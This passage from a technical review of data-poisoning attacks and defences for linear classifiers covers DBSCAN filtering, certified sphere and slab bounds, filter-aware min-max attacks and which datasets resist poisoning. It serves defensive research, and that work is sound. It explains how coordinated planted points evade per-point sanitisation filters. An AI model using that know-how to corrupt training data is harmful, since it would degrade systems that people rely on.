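up to constants and logarithms, where κ is a parameter of the proof that must stay below 1/8. Uneven data need more. The number of coordinates d does not appear. A standard argument would bring it in through the VC dimension of balls, which is d + 1. Ding and colleagues avoid this with an earlier result that distorts distances by a factor of at most 1 ± κ and bounds the VC dimension in terms of ρ and κ alone.

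The last column of the table sets κ to 1/8, the most favourable value.

| Δ/δ | ρ | (Δ/δ)^(2ρ) | With the other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 10 | 5 | 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2 | 20 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 3.8 × 10³⁷ |
| 10 | 20 | 10⁴⁰ | 3.4 × 10⁶⁵ |

A simpler count gives much smaller numbers. About (2Δ/δ)^ρ balls of radius δ/2 cover the region, and any ball of radius δ inside the region contains one of them, so it is enough for each covering ball inside the region to contain more than m points. With Δ/δ = 10 and ρ = 5, there are 3.2 million covering balls, and if about 100 million examples were evenly spread, each ball would probably contain more than five. With ρ = 20, there are 10²⁶ balls. The factor of two in the exponent therefore comes from the proof, but exponential growth in ρ is unavoidable if every part of the region must contain sample points.

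Ding and colleagues say their bound is probably too conservative, because it requires the filter to remove every planted point, and a learner can do well even if some remain.

### When the premises fail

Ding and colleagues justify the distance assumption using the example of flipped labels. If a gap separates the two classes, a negative point mislabeled +1 is at least the width of the gap from the positive region. An adversary that chooses its own points has no reason to keep that distance.

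Planted points near the clean region do little harm by themselves. If the clean data have margin γ and every planted point lies within δ < γ of the region that matches its label, the true halfspace still classifies all of them correctly, so the sample stays separable. Any halfspace that fits the sample then has low clean error when n is large compared with d. However, DBSCAN follows chains, so one planted point closer than δ can link others further out to the clean cluster. The theorem's assumption must therefore hold for every planted point. If the classes touch or overlap, flipped labels can lie arbitrarily close to the wrong region, and the required sample size grows without limit as δ shrinks.

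High intrinsic dimension makes distances uninformative. In a standard Gaussian cloud with d = 10,000, two clean points are typically 141 apart. The cloud looks the same in every direction, so a planted point of length √d has the same distribution of distances to the clean points as a clean point of that length. But many planted copies at one location are at distance zero from each other. If r is too small to link the clean points, the copies form the largest cluster, and DBSCAN keeps them and discards the clean data.

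The region must also be connected. If some people write a 7 with a crossbar and others without, the sevens may form two clusters, and DBSCAN would throw away the smaller one. The smoothness condition excludes even a cube, because the radius of curvature is zero at its edges.

Because δ is unknown in practice, Ding and colleagues set m = 5 and adjust r until the largest cluster contains as many points as the sample does without the planted ones. This requires the learner to know how many points the adversary planted.

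### Experiments with DBSCAN

Ding and colleagues generated two curved surfaces, one for each class, from random polynomials and drew 5,000 points from each. They used 30% of the 10,000 points for training and repeated every experiment 20 times. With 100 coordinates and 6% poisoned data, the accuracy of most methods fell sharply when the degree of the polynomials rose from 25 to 65. Increasing the number of coordinates from 50 to 200 at degree 40 had less effect. When they varied the poisoned share from 4% to 10%, DBSCAN's accuracy was much more stable than that of the other defences.

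The paper itself calls the degree only a "rough indicator" of the doubling dimension. A polynomial of higher degree can bend more sharply without depending on more variables. A tightly folded surface resembles a higher-dimensional one at coarse scales, but the theorem also treats sharp curvature as a separate difficulty. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of dimension from the effect of curvature.

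They then tested three real data sets: Letter (1,520 points, 16 coordinates), Mushrooms (8,124 points, 112 coordinates) and Satimage (2,236 points, 36 coordinates). One attack flipped chosen labels. The other, min-max, planted new points and comes from *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). The table gives F1 scores on Mushrooms for poisoned shares from 4% to 10%. This score is the harmonic mean of the share of removed points that were planted and the share of planted points that the filter removed.

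| Filter removes points that are | Flipped labels | Min-max |
|---|---|---|
| outside the largest DBSCAN cluster | 0.72–0.86 | 0.72–0.87 |
| far from their class centre (sphere) | 0.34–0.40 | 0.65–0.69 |
| far out along the line between the centres (slab) | below 0.1 | 0.17–0.30 |
| badly fitted by a first classifier (loss) | below 0.1 to 0.60 | below 0.1 to 0.37 |
| far from their nearest neighbours | below 0.1 | below 0.1 to 0.17 |

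DBSCAN's score rises with the poisoned share. If the filter removes exactly as many points as the adversary planted, a score of 0.72 at 4% poisoning means that it misses 28% of the planted points, or about 1.1% of the data, and removes an equal number of clean points instead. At 10% poisoning, the planted points it misses make up 1.3% to 1.4% of the data. This would be consistent with the filter mistaking a roughly constant number of clean points in sparse regions for planted ones at every noise rate.

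In the longer version of their paper, Ding and colleagues report that DBSCAN scored 1.00 throughout on Letter. On Satimage it scored between 0.95 and 1.00, but the sphere filter did about as well there against flipped labels, scoring 0.98 to 1.00.

Both attacks came from earlier work, and neither was adapted to DBSCAN. Koh and colleagues designed min-max to evade other filters, including the sphere and slab, so the min-max scores compare DBSCAN with filters that the attack was designed to evade. The scores show that DBSCAN finds planted points that sit apart from the clean data, and the theorem also assumes this separation. An attack designed to evade DBSCAN would be a harder test.

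### Certified bounds for sphere and slab filters

Steinhardt and colleagues had already proposed in 2017 a way to assess a filter without trying attacks one by one. They calculate an approximate limit on the damage from every possible set of planted points. Their sphere filter keeps a point x with label y if its distance from the class centre μ_y is at most some radius. Their slab filter keeps it if

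|(x − μ_y)·(μ_y − μ_−y)| ≤ s_y,

where μ_−y is the centre of the other class and s_y is a threshold.

Suppose the adversary adds ηn points to n clean ones. For any vector w, the hinge loss of the trained classifier on the clean data, averaged over the n clean examples, is at most

(average hinge loss of w on the clean data) + η · (largest hinge loss of w on any point that passes the filter).

The bound holds because the learner minimises the total loss, so its total cannot exceed that of w. The planted points' loss is never negative, so leaving it out of the learner's total gives a bound on the clean part. For example, if w has an average clean loss of 0.02 and no permitted point has a loss above 2, then with η = 3% the bound is 0.08. A misclassified point has a loss of at least 1, so the error on the clean sample is then at most 8%. The bound is a convex function of w, so a computer can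 search for the w that minimises it.

This calculation gives a guarantee only if the loss on new data is close to the loss on the clean training data and the clean points that the filter removes do not matter much. It also requires the clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing filters at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a system in use.

The first filter tested uses the true class centres. On the MNIST digits 1 and 7 and on Dogfish, no attempted attack raised the error above 4%, even when the planted points numbered 30% of the clean sample. The certified upper bounds on the error were 7% and 10%. On the two text collections, Enron and IMDB, the filter ruled out few harmful points, and the certified bound was far above the error caused by the best attack.

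In practice, a filter has to estimate the centres from the poisoned sample. When 30% of the points were planted, they moved the estimated centres and rotated the slab, and the error reached 40% on the digits and 22% on Dogfish. With 5% or less, the bounds for both data sets stayed low.

### Attacks that take the filter into account

Koh and colleagues tested five filters in 2018: the sphere, slab, loss and nearest-neighbour filters, and one that removes points far from a low-dimensional subspace fitted to the data. Each filter discarded 5% of each class, and the adversary added 3% poisoned data. Their own attacks still raised the error of a linear support vector machine from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. None of the older attacks they tried got past the filters.

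The filters fail because they evaluate each point separately, while an adversary can coordinate its points so that each one looks normal. The loss filter also fits its first classifier to the poisoned sample, so the planted points influence that classifier and need not have a high loss under it.

Stronger regularisation did not reliably help either. Koh and colleagues found that it can make the learner more vulnerable, because the classifier is less able to fit the few planted points.

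The experiments favour the adversary, which knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Enron and IMDB also have more coordinates than training examples. Enron has about 5,100 coordinates and 4,137 examples, and IMDB has 89,527 coordinates and 25,000 examples. The digit dataset has 784 coordinates and 13,007 examples.

### Which data sets resist poisoning

In 2023, Suya and colleagues asked why the same attacks ruin some data sets and barely affect others. They measured three quantities along w, the normal vector of the classifier trained on clean data: the distance between the class averages, the spread within the classes, and the range that permitted planted points can cover. The table gives their results for a linear support vector machine with 3% planted points and no filter.

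| Data set | Clean error | Increase, in points | Class distance ÷ spread | Class distance ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

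Their text puts the increase on Dogfish at about 9 points, which is closer to the final error of 8.7%.

A dataset with low error on clean data can still be vulnerable to the attack. Removing the 3% of emails nearest the boundary makes Enron almost perfectly separable, but the attack does as much damage as before. Adult has a high clean error, yet it resists the attack well. For Adult, though, the two ratios predict the increase in error only if one computes them from the test points that the clean classifier gets right, as in the table.

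Suya and colleagues also proved an upper bound, which amounts to the bound of Steinhardt and colleagues with the clean classifier as w. Suppose the class averages have scores w·x + b of −1 and +1. On MNIST 6–9, the permitted range is then about 8.3, which allows a hinge loss of up to 9.3 and adds at most 0.28 to the bound at 3% poisoning. On Enron, the permitted range is about 200 and the added term is about 6, which is too large to limit an error rate, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound ranks the two data sets correctly but is far above the 2.7 points that the attacks achieved on the digits.

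They worked out the best possible attack exactly for two Gaussian classes on a line, in a simplified model where w can only be 1 or −1. If planted points can lie far enough out, the attack reverses the classifier, as happened to the averaging rule when d exceeded 1,444. Otherwise it can only shift the boundary.

Filtering reduced the attack's effect on Enron only a little. The attack raised the error from 2.9% to 34.8% without a filter, and from 3.2% to 28.8% with a sphere and slab filter. The filter shrank the permitted range so much that the last ratio in the table rose from 0.01 to 0.11, not far below that of MNIST 4–9. But the classes overlapped as much as before, and no outlier filter can change that. Suya and colleagues describe their findings as correlations, and the findings are based on seven data sets, two of which are versions of Enron.

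### Linear classifiers on pretrained features

Many practitioners now fit a linear classifier to the output of a network that someone else has trained, instead of to raw pixels or word counts. A good network can move the classes further apart, which should make poisoning harder.

Suya and colleagues tested this on small photographs of trucks and ships from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They took features from LeNet, an early image network, and from ResNet18, a deeper one, stopped after different numbers of training rounds. They assumed the learner rejects any example with a feature outside the range seen in clean data. The better the network, the less an attack raised the error, and the increase had a correlation of −0.98 with each of the two ratios. The conclusions were similar when the networks had not been trained on trucks or ships. These are small networks, and the adversary could not tamper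 with their training.

Pretrained features are not enough to protect a classifier. Dogfish's 2,048 coordinates come from Inception-v3, a large image network for its time, but adding 3% planted points raised the error more than tenfold. Dogfish has only 1,800 training images, and the permitted range is wide compared with the distance between the classes.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) studies the same situation from the adversary's side. The network is fixed and trustworthy, and the adversary can only add examples to the labelled data for the linear classifier. The labelled data are either the images used for pretraining or a new data set, and the paper studies both cases.

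More recent work has not established how well defences work against attacks. The September 2026 preprint by Khan and Abusager compares two attacks on logistic regression, linear support vector machines and random forests, but it does not test stronger defences or optimised attacks.

The lethal dose conjecture, from 2022, suggests another way good features could help. As Suya and colleagues describe it, the conjecture is that when an attack targets a single test point, a data set of N examples can tolerate about N/n insertions, deletions or changes, where n is the number of clean examples the most data-efficient learner needs to classify that point correctly. With N = 10,000, if better features lowered n from 1,000 to 50, the tolerance would rise from about 10 examples to about 200, ignoring constants. Apart from a logarithm, N/n is also the rate that Kearns and Li's conversion achieves for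 malicious noise. The conjecture does not provide a way to find the most data-efficient learner, and n is usually unknown.
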